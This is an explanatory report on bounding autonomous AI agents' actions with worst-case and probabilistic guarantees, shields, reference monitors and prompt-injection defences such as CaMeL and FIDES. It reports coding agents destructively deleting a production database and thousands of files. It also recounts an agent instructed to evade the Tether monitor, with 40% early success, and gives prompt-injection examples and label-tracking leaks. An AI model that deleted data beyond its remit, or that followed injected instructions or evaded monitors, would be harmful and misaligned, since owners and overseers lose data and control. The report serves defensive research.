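# Constraining the actions of autonomous AI agents: probabilistic versus worst-case guarantees

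## What does it mean to guarantee what an AI agent will not do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions one after another, usually by calling software tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. Some of these actions are irreversible, so the people who deploy agents want limits on what an agent may do, and reasons to trust those limits before the agent starts work. A worst-case guarantee rules out harm in every course of events that its assumptions allow. A probabilistic guarantee sets a maximum chance of harm, such as one in ten thousand per task. Both ideas predate today's agents and come from control engineering, operations research and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups them together as systems guaranteed to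 meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

### The agent loop

Most current agents run a large language model inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the changes the agent has made to the user's machine along the way, rather than the closing message.

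An agent can make such changes faster than any person can check them. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. A 30-hour outage followed, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment when it treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into live working files. The story relies on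 the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to serve as an example. An overseer can notice and repair a reversible mistake, but only a limit already in force when the command runs helps against an irreversible one.

### A file-system agent as a mathematical model

To prove anything about an agent, we need a model of what its actions do. Consider an agent whose task is to delete old test folders on a computer that also holds live files. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, which here means the files and folders that exist. An action is one tool call, such as listing a folder or deleting it. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a planning system for language-model agents, models tool calls the same way. Each call returns a result and may change the environment's state, but a read-only call does not change it. In the folder example,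 a state is unsafe if a live file is gone.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Suppose that deleting a test folder removes only that folder with probability 0.999, and with probability 0.001 also removes live files because the folder contained a junction. The model needs these probabilities because it leaves out which folders contain junctions, and a richer model that recorded every junction would not need them here.

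A strategy, usually called a "policy" or "controller" in the technical literature, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. In general, it takes the whole history and returns a probability for each available action. This suits a language model, whose prompt contains the earlier calls and whose output involves random sampling. Once the strategy is fixed, every sequence of events in the mathematical model has a definite probability. The horizon is the number of actions a guarantee covers, and a longer horizon can greatly increase the risk. If deleting one folder carries a 0.1% risk to live files and the risks are independent, deleting 100 folders carries a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

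An action filter is a program between an agent and its environment that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it runs. A filter computed from a mathematical model of the environment is called a shield. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calls a filter sound if it prevents every violation, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes, and transparent if it never blocks or alters a compliant course of action. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a filter that blocks everything is sound.

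Filters are attractive because proving that one works doesn't require analyzing the language model. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats the environment as a deterministic system and proposes a filter that rejects any action leading to a state that breaks a security rule. The agent then never enters such a state, whatever the model outputs. For the folder agent, such a filter would trace every path to its true location and refuse any deletion that reaches outside the test folders.

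This works only if the filter can compute what an action will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that once an agent can use a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are bounded, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a generally fast method for problems of that kind. A filter can work out the effect of "delete this folder", but in general it can't work out the effect of "run this script". Useful guarantees therefore tend to concern restricted tools, simplified models and finite horizons.

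### The parts of a guarantee

A full guarantee specifies the event it excludes, the horizon over which it holds, the range of circumstances it covers, the assumptions behind it and, if it was calculated using data, the confidence level. "The agent will not delete live files" specifies only the event, so it is not yet a guarantee.

Claims about language-model agents are weakest for long sequences of actions, where steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies found in searches in May 2026. It found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing limits, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences of steps. No system gave a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

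Assumptions connect the model to the machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the connection as an implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The real system w in its environment e satisfies the real guarantee G if two conditions hold: the model m, with the data x used to build it, satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for u, the pairing of that model with the real world. Without A, the proof applies only to the model. The three researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, and they observe that engineers rarely write such assumptions down in a precise, testable form.

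One assumption behind the folder agent's filter is that every deletion passes through it, which is easy to get wrong. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run) applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

Doubt about an assumption can be expressed as a probability, which turns an absolute guarantee about a model into a probabilistic one about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around an explicit world model, a safety specification and a verifier, gives a simple example. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a strategy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%.

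Confidence is easy to confuse with the risk itself. Suppose an analyst uses a sample to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an agent's chance of causing harm is below one in ten thousand per task. The one in ten thousand is a bound on the agent's risk, while the 95% describes how reliably the sampling procedure produces true bounds. Up to one time in twenty, such a procedure gives a false bound, and the true risk may then be far higher.

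### Three kinds of limit

Write B for the set of unsafe states, H for the horizon and sₜ for the state after t actions. A worst-case limit requires that

for every run the assumptions allow: sₜ ∉ B for all t ≤ H.

Checking a worst-case guarantee requires a list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. The folder agent without a filter fails because its very first deletion could lose live files. With the path-tracing filter, the agent passes if the filter works as described.

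A probabilistic limit fixes a risk budget δ, the highest chance of harm allowed over the task. With P for the transition probabilities and σ for the strategy, it requires that

Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ H | P, σ) ≤ δ.

With a budget of 10%, the unfiltered agent may delete 100 folders (9.5%) but not 110 (10.4%). In a finite model with a finite horizon, a worst-case limit on chance outcomes is the same as a budget of zero. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accordingly treats a formal proof of safety as the special case where a sound probability bound is zero. A bound is sound if the true risk is never higher than the bound.

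A robust probabilistic limit drops the pretence that anyone knows P exactly. It replaces P with an uncertainty set 𝒰, the collection of probability models that the evidence has not ruled out, and requires that

max over P ∈ 𝒰 of Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ H | P, σ) ≤ δ.

Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent, conventionally called nature, who picks the least favourable probabilities in the set. If we know only that the risk per deletion is between 0.05% and 0.2%, the risk over 100 deletions is between 4.9% and 18%, and a robust limit has to be based on 18%.

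### What the worst case ranges over

The phrase "worst case" is confusing because it can refer to different things. It can mean that every possible outcome must be safe, however unlikely. It can also refer to the worst case over unknown probabilities, as in the robust limit, or over the strategies that the agent might follow and that an attacker might use against it. A guarantee can cover the worst case for one of these and allow a small risk for another.

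*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a guarantee that is both worst-case and probabilistic. Its monitor uses detectors that give lower and upper bounds on probabilities, such as the probability that a document contains personal information. From these, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state. This bound holds for every joint probability distribution consistent with the detectors' bounds, but it limits the probability of an unsafe state rather than ruling one out.

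*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) writes the probability of an event as a function of two strategies, one for the agent and one for the environment, which picks the transition probabilities after the agent has acted. An analyst can fix the agent's strategy and take the maximum probability over the environment's strategies, or take the maximum over both, which covers any language model that might choose the agent's actions.

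The difference can be large. Suppose the folder agent's filter checks each folder for junctions and misses one with probability at most 0.001, and suppose 2% of folders contain a junction. If the agent picks folders without regard to junctions, the risk is at most 0.00002 per deletion, or 0.2% over 100 deletions. A guarantee that must hold for any strategy has to cover an agent that seeks out junctions, which raises the bound over 100 deletions to 10%. This bound is worst-case about the agent but still probabilistic about the filter, because it assumes that misses occur at random. An attacker who knew which junctions the filter overlooks could make a miss certain. Ray similarly argues that when a language model judges proposed actions, an error rate measured on harmless data does not carry over to an attacker who rewrites the model's input.

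It therefore matters what the mathematical opponent represents. In *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), it can represent nature, attackers or distribution shift (a change in conditions between design and use). For people, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and checking safety against each one.

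### Testing and training

A test that finds no failures is evidence of safety but does not guarantee it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Test results can support a probabilistic limit on failure if the tester states how the test cases were drawn, assumes that real cases come from the same source, and gives a confidence level. Even then, it is statistically hard to show through testing that the risk of a rare harm is very small.

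Training that makes harm less likely usually improves the agent's strategy, but it doesn't bound what the new strategy will do. Neither do instructions in the prompt or penalties during training. As Dai and colleagues write, "prompts are not enforceable constraints, and soft penalties are not hard feasibility." A model told to stay inside the test folders will probably do so, but the instruction alone gives us no number for that probability.

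### Two views of the choice

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop held at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, compares worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees give strong assurance even in extreme scenarios, but they scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems and handle uncertainty more naturally. However, they can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice. The participants also worried that overestimating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. They suggested training AI systems in line with both kinds of guarantee.

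*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) favors probabilistic over deterministic safety for AI that controls physical machines such as cars and robots. It defines residual risk as the expected value of f(x), where x is a scenario and f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if not. Deterministic safety requires f(x) = 0 in every scenario, while probabilistic safety requires a proof that the residual risk is below a threshold θ, which engineers then lower step by step.

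They argue for probabilistic guarantees mainly on grounds of feasibility. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment, so proofs that cover every scenario become either impractical or so conservative that they rule out safe behaviour. To their knowledge, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never crash. They also point out that society already accepts risk thresholds, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects.

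The argument is strongest for open roads and weaker for a folder agent, where a filter can check the one dangerous command exactly. He and his colleagues would still use worst-case proof, showing that f(x) = 0 throughout a region of scenarios that formal methods can handle, and would bound the risk statistically outside it. That bound has to account for sampling error and for how the simulated machine and environment each differ from the real ones. They consider probabilistic safety no less reliable than deterministic safety, but this depends on measuring both differences, which they acknowledge is hard.

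## How can an agent be kept from ever reaching a forbidden state?

Blocking only the last harmful action can be too late, because an agent may already have started something it can't stop. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. They show how to compute a shield that plans ahead, which researchers now call the classical shield.

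### Working backwards from harm

The computation needs a list of states, the actions available in each, and the states each action can lead to, but no probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game: the agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state.

Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. In simplified notation, the algorithm starts from the set B of unsafe states and builds a danger region U in rounds:

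U₀ = B

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : for every action a available in s, Post(s, a) contains a state in Uₖ}

It stops when a round adds nothing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can guarantee that it avoids harm. In each state s of W, the shield allows exactly the actions a for which Post(s, a) lies entirely inside W.

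Suppose the folder agent has two ways to clear out old test folders. It can delete them itself after tracing every path to its true location, or it can queue a background script that doesn't check for junctions. The script may start at any moment after the agent queues it, and nobody can stop it once it is running.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | delete with path check | Done |
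| Idle | queue the script | Queued |
| Queued | wait | Queued, Running |
| Queued | cancel | Idle, Running |
| Running | wait | Done, Lost |
| Done | stop | Done |
| Lost (live files gone) | stop | Lost |

The danger region starts as {Lost}. Round one adds Running, because its only action can end in Lost. Round two adds Queued, because waiting and cancelling can both end in Running. Round three adds nothing, because Idle has an action that leads only to Done, and Done leads only to itself. The winning region is therefore {Idle, Done}, and the shield blocks only the action of queueing the script. A filter that looked only one step ahead would have allowed that action, because Queued is not itself a forbidden state.

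The result depends on details of the model. If cancelling always worked, Queued would belong to the winning region. The shield would then let the agent queue the script, but the agent's only permitted next action would be to cancel it.

The same method handles rules about timing. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with an inlet valve that has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. They combine the rule and a model of the tank into a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second while nothing flows out, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank before the valve is allowed to close.

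A shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The second kind also works after training is over, and the agent needs no information about it, so it suits a company that deploys a language model it can't retrain.

### Why a local check is enough

The classical shield checks only the current state and the proposed action, but its guarantee covers the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe its two strengths in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. It is safe, meaning that an agent that starts in W never reaches an unsafe state, whatever strategy it follows. It is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never blocks any action of a strategy that already has zero chance of reaching an unsafe state.

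Safety follows by induction. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, since otherwise the algorithm would have moved that state into U. Every allowed action leads back into W, whatever the environment does. So however many actions the agent takes, it never leaves W, which contains no unsafe states.

To show permissiveness, suppose the shield blocks action a in state s. Then a has a positive probability of leading to some state in U. From any state that the algorithm added in round k, every available action has a positive probability of leading to a state added in an earlier round, so there is a positive probability of reaching B within k steps. Any strategy that might reach s and take a therefore carries some risk, so the shield blocks no zero-risk strategy.

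A local check is enough when the risk limit is zero, because whether a state belongs to W doesn't depend on how the agent got there. When the limit is above zero, what the agent may still do depends on the risks it has already taken, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then be both safe and maximally permissive.

How much a shield permits also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, the action would be risky in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. The action may be safe in the real environment, so a coarse model leads to needless blocking. If the environment does something the model rules out, their construction counts this as a win for the agent, and the guarantee no longer holds after that.

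### The cost of tolerating no risk

Suppose a disk fault can make the folder agent's path check fail with probability one in a billion. Deleting with the check can now lead from Idle to Lost, so both actions in Idle can enter the danger region. The algorithm adds Idle to U in round three, and no strategy qualifies any more. If we give the agent a "do nothing" action, Idle returns to the winning region, but the shield then allows only that action there.

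The classical shield treats a one-in-a-billion risk the same as a certainty. Heck and colleagues point out that it may therefore block most actions, even though it is maximally permissive, and that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings. An engineer can get a usable shield by leaving disk faults out of the model, but the worst-case guarantee then applies only if no disk fault occurs.

Control engineers use related methods for cars, robots and other machines whose state varies continuously. Reachability analysis computes the set of states from which a disturbance could force a collision, which is the continuous counterpart of U. With standard grid-based methods, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An engineer can avoid that computation if they can find a suitable control barrier function h, which is zero or positive on a set of safe states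 and negative outside it. The filter then allows only control inputs that keep dh/dt ≥ −αh for some fixed α > 0. As the machine nears the boundary of the safe set, h approaches zero, and the condition prevents h from becoming negative.

### What a software monitor can enforce

In computer security, the counterpart of a shield is the reference monitor, which James P. Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It intercepts every security-relevant request and checks it against a set of rules before the request takes effect. To be trustworthy, it must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify.

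A reference monitor often needs no backward computation, because the harm has to pass through a call that the monitor can refuse, such as a command to delete a production database. As long as refusing is always possible and safe, the monitor can wait until that call. But if a queued script's deletions would bypass the monitor, the monitor has to refuse the request to queue the script.

Proofs about a monitor or other action filter can leave out the language model. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) model the AI as able to take any action, and require the software layer around it to enforce its boundary for every possible output. Their guarantee covers only properties that the layer can enforce at that boundary.

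Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized exactly which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result, a run's own actions must determine whether it complies, and any violation must occur at a definite point in the run. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Two examples are "Never delete anything outside the test folders" and "Never send email after reading the payroll file." A monitor can enforce the second with a small state machine that records whether the agent has read the file.

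"Eventually restore the backup" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still comply later. A ban on revealing a secret through the agent's behaviour is not a safety property either. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the agent would have produced if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

Basin et al. distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce the rule "delete the customer export within an hour", because it can't stop time from passing. A monitor that can also insert actions could delete the file itself, and such monitors can enforce more than safety properties.

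### Proofs about a rule set

Even a perfect monitor will enforce mistaken rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that unit tests can miss inputs that occur in production, and that an AI agent that writes rules to fit the existing tests may fail badly in production. Google's remedy is to prove properties of a rule set for all inputs with Z3, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

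The usual approach is to search for a counterexample. Suppose an operator allows an agent to read all of the company's code repositories but to write only to the one for documentation. Someone then proposes a rule that permits every kind of request to any company repository. The solver gets the question

∃r : proposed(r) ∧ ¬boundary(r)

which asks whether there is a request r that the proposed rule allows and the operator's boundary forbids. Here the solver would return an example, such as a write to the payments repository. If it finds instead that no such request can exist, that is a proof covering every request that the formulas can describe, including ones that nobody thought of testing.

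NVIDIA uses this approach in OpenShell, its open-source sandbox for agents. A supervisor program checks each outgoing request against the rules, and for some kinds of traffic it can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how to encode an OpenShell rule set as logical formulas and use Z3 to answer containment questions, much as Amazon's cloud business had earlier done for its customers' permissions. The motivation is that human reviewers cannot keep up with long-running agents, whose permissions keep changing.

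Watson submitted code in April 2026 that includes two built-in questions: whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write to a service that its operator meant to be read-only. According to NVIDIA, the prover can also check the permissions, including any access that outside service providers contribute, against limits set by the operator. It either proves that the modelled permissions stay within those limits or produces a concrete example of an action that exceeds them.

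A prototype that compared proposed rules with an upper limit could not yet model several OpenShell features, including deny rules and restrictions on query parameters. It treated them as unsupported rather than assuming they were harmless. This is the safe choice, but it means some acceptable changes still need a human reviewer.

A containment proof shows what the rules permit, but not what the agent will do within them. For example, an agent with write access to the documentation can still fill it with nonsense. The proof also assumes that the supervisor enforces the rules as the formulas describe.

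A correct proof may still prove the wrong theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that was asked to translate the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal logic and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A proof about permissions can be empty in the same way. If a typing error leaves a rule set that allows no uploads, then "every upload goes to an approved host" is true of it.

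Comparing rule sets is much easier than predicting what a script will do, because the rule language can be deliberately limited. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as a reason for moving OpenShell to Cedar, an existing open language for access rules. Comparing Cedar rule sets is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether one allows more than another. Raman also expects Cedar to open a path to rules about the order of events.

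### Rules that depend on earlier actions

OpenShell's containment proofs concern one action at a time. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such checks miss. An agent may upload a status report to an outside website, but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report file, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a filter that judges each command by itself has to allow both or block both.

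The Tether system gives each file a sensitivity label and updates the labels as data moves. Copying the inventory into the report makes the report sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. Its rules can also refer to the agent's privileges and to the most sensitive data the agent has read so far.

Applying such rules requires knowing what a command does, and no algorithm can work this out in advance for every script, so Tether first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of simplified action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the rules allow all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the copy. A network request cannot be undone, so Tether holds each one back until it has checked everything the command has done up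 to that point.

The translation is deliberately pessimistic. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats this as a transfer of data from A to B, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This produces some false alarms but avoids missing a transfer.

The part of Tether that applies the rules is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved four general properties of it:

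- Adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial by an existing rule.
- No other rule can bypass a rule set that the author has marked as required.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the security labels, the privileges and the record of what the agent has read unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule set from their experiments. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, data labeled "secret" never reaches it. Another is that the rules deny every change to protected system files, apart from listed exceptions. The proofs use the same kind of induction as the shield's safety proof. They show that no allowed action leads out of the set of acceptable states, so the properties hold for action sequences of any length. If Tether translates commands into actions correctly, it comes close to the whole-task guarantee that Dantas and colleagues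 had found missing.

Sistla and colleagues had not proved that part. When they told an AI agent to get around the monitor in ten test tasks, early versions let 40% of the attacks through, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file several names. The proofs about the rules would have been just as valid for those early versions. After repairs, the share of attacks that succeeded fell to zero by the third version.

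The main experiment replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. With its default settings, Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's rules as text, Auto Mode stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer of the harmful ones, 89.2%.

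These figures favour Tether because Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which it could trace and model every action, which excluded runs with background processes or database queries. They also refined the rules by testing them on benchmark runs, so both error rates could be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

The 4.7% also doesn't measure how many tasks a live agent would fail to finish, because a live agent might respond to a refusal by finding a permitted way to do the same job, which isn't possible in a replay. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and an operator might well want to hear about those. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the disk, which opened secret files along the way. The researchers say that their tracing tool, strace, slowed the experiments considerably, and they propose faster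 replacements.

Tether can block an agent's use of background processes and databases entirely, but this also prevents legitimate uses. Harm that lies in the content of a permitted action is harder to prevent. An agent allowed to edit a program can plant a flaw in it without breaking any rule about files, privileges or network access. According to the researchers, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can be judged only by inspecting content. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

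## Can a hard limit hold when an attacker controls what the agent reads?

A classifier is a weak basis for a hard limit when someone is trying to fool it, and agents constantly read text that strangers can write. Web pages, emails, shared files and tool outputs all enter the same prompt as the user's request, and a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

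### Why a detector gives no worst-case limit

A detector's measured error rate doesn't predict how well it will perform against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the injections in a test collection. An attacker who tries 100 variants, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past it, has a 63% chance that at least one works, and can then reuse the successful variant. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.

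A hard limit has to hold even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The designs that attempt this track where each piece of data came from (its provenance) and restrict what data from each source can influence, regardless of whether the text looks malicious.

### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program. If Alice asks her agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary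 to Bob, the program might be:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", emails)
send_message(to="Bob", body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes this program before any tool has returned anything, so nothing in the emails can add a fourth line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a practical drawback. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to process it, but the privileged model must write the processing code without having seen the output's format, so someone has to document the formats in advance.

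An attacker can still corrupt the values that a fixed program uses. If the program took the recipient's address from an email, whoever wrote the email could choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels values with where they came from and where they may go, and carries those labels over to any new values computed from them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a rule. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these rules as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. The interpreter thus acts as a reference monitor that also tracks the origins of every argument.

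The limit depends on accurate label tracking, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in it. One gap involves assignments that the program skips. Suppose a program sets a public variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the account balance is below a threshold. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. If the balance isn't below the threshold, the program skips the second assignment, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then pass this information to an outsider without breaking a rule.

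The other gap lies outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether the rules block an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks require a program with a particular structure, and CaMeL's design gives the attacker no direct way to write the program. But there is no proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound, and the CaMeL paper calls formalization a crucial direction for further work.

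Garby and colleagues built an alternative in Lean, the proof-checking language also used for Tether's rules. They proved that their interpreter tracks labels correctly for every program in its language, including programs that a model generates while running. The theorem concerns where labelled data can flow and doesn't guarantee that every benchmark attack will fail. Attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks.

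### FIDES: labels that spread

A CaMeL program can branch on a value, but the privileged model can't read an email and then think of a new step. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop and plans one call at a time. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which in its richer form is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

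T ⊔ U = U

R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂

Here ⊔ means "combined with", and R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the entire prompt. Once an untrusted email enters the prompt, every later tool call the model proposes counts as untrusted.

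An action filter checks these labels before each call, using two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it came from a trusted prompt. Its strict form also requires trusted arguments. The permitted-flow rule lets the agent send data only to people with permission to read it. An operator can require both rules for a tool or accept either one. Accepting either lets Alice deliberately send a private document to someone who doesn't yet have permission to read it, because her request is trusted.

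With these rules alone, reading one email could stop the agent from doing anything consequential afterwards. To avoid this, when a tool returns something with a stricter label than the prompt, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. It can also inspect the variable, but then the prompt takes on the variable's label.

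### One email task, step by step

Suppose the permitted readers of the three emails in Alice's earlier request are {Alice, Bob, Carol}, {Alice, Bob} and {Alice, Bob, Dan}. The rule for sending messages requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient who may read the content.

| Step | New data and its label | Label of the planning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | the request: trusted, anyone may read | trusted, anyone |
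| The agent reads the emails | `#emails`: untrusted, Alice and Bob | unchanged |
| The quarantined model summarizes them | `#summary`: untrusted, Alice and Bob | unchanged |
| The agent proposes sending `#summary` to Bob | call and recipient: trusted; message: untrusted, Alice and Bob | unchanged |

The filter allows the message because the planning model chose the action and the recipient from Alice's words alone, and Bob may read all three emails.

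Suppose Dan's email contains an instruction to send the whole mailbox to Dan. The planning model never reads that instruction. The quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tools, so it can only return a bad summary. If the planning model had read the emails itself, its prompt would have become untrusted, and the filter would have blocked the message to Bob even if Dan's email had been harmless.

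The task becomes much harder if the user instead asks, "If any of the emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar," because whether to create an event now depends on what strangers wrote. Costa and colleagues propose that the quarantined model answer only yes or no, with a label that records this restriction. A rule can then let the planning model act on the answer, since an attacker controls only one bit. That bit is still enough to trigger an unwanted calendar entry, and an agent that asks many such questions lets the attacker control many bits. Their experiments did not use this feature.

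### What the labels guarantee

FIDES gives a worst-case guarantee that every tool call that runs satisfies the rule for that tool, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the models output. The guarantee assumes that the initial labels are correct, that every call passes through the filter, and that the user, the tool descriptions and the tools are trustworthy.

For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of a particular sequence of tool calls. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

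if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

So no sequence of calls copies secret data into a public place. But this property applies to a fixed sequence of calls, and the choice of sequence can itself reveal a secret. If an agent reads a private medical file and then books a cardiologist, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the file. A stronger property, noninterference, would also prevent this kind of leak, but enforcing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after the agent has called any tool that may read secrets.

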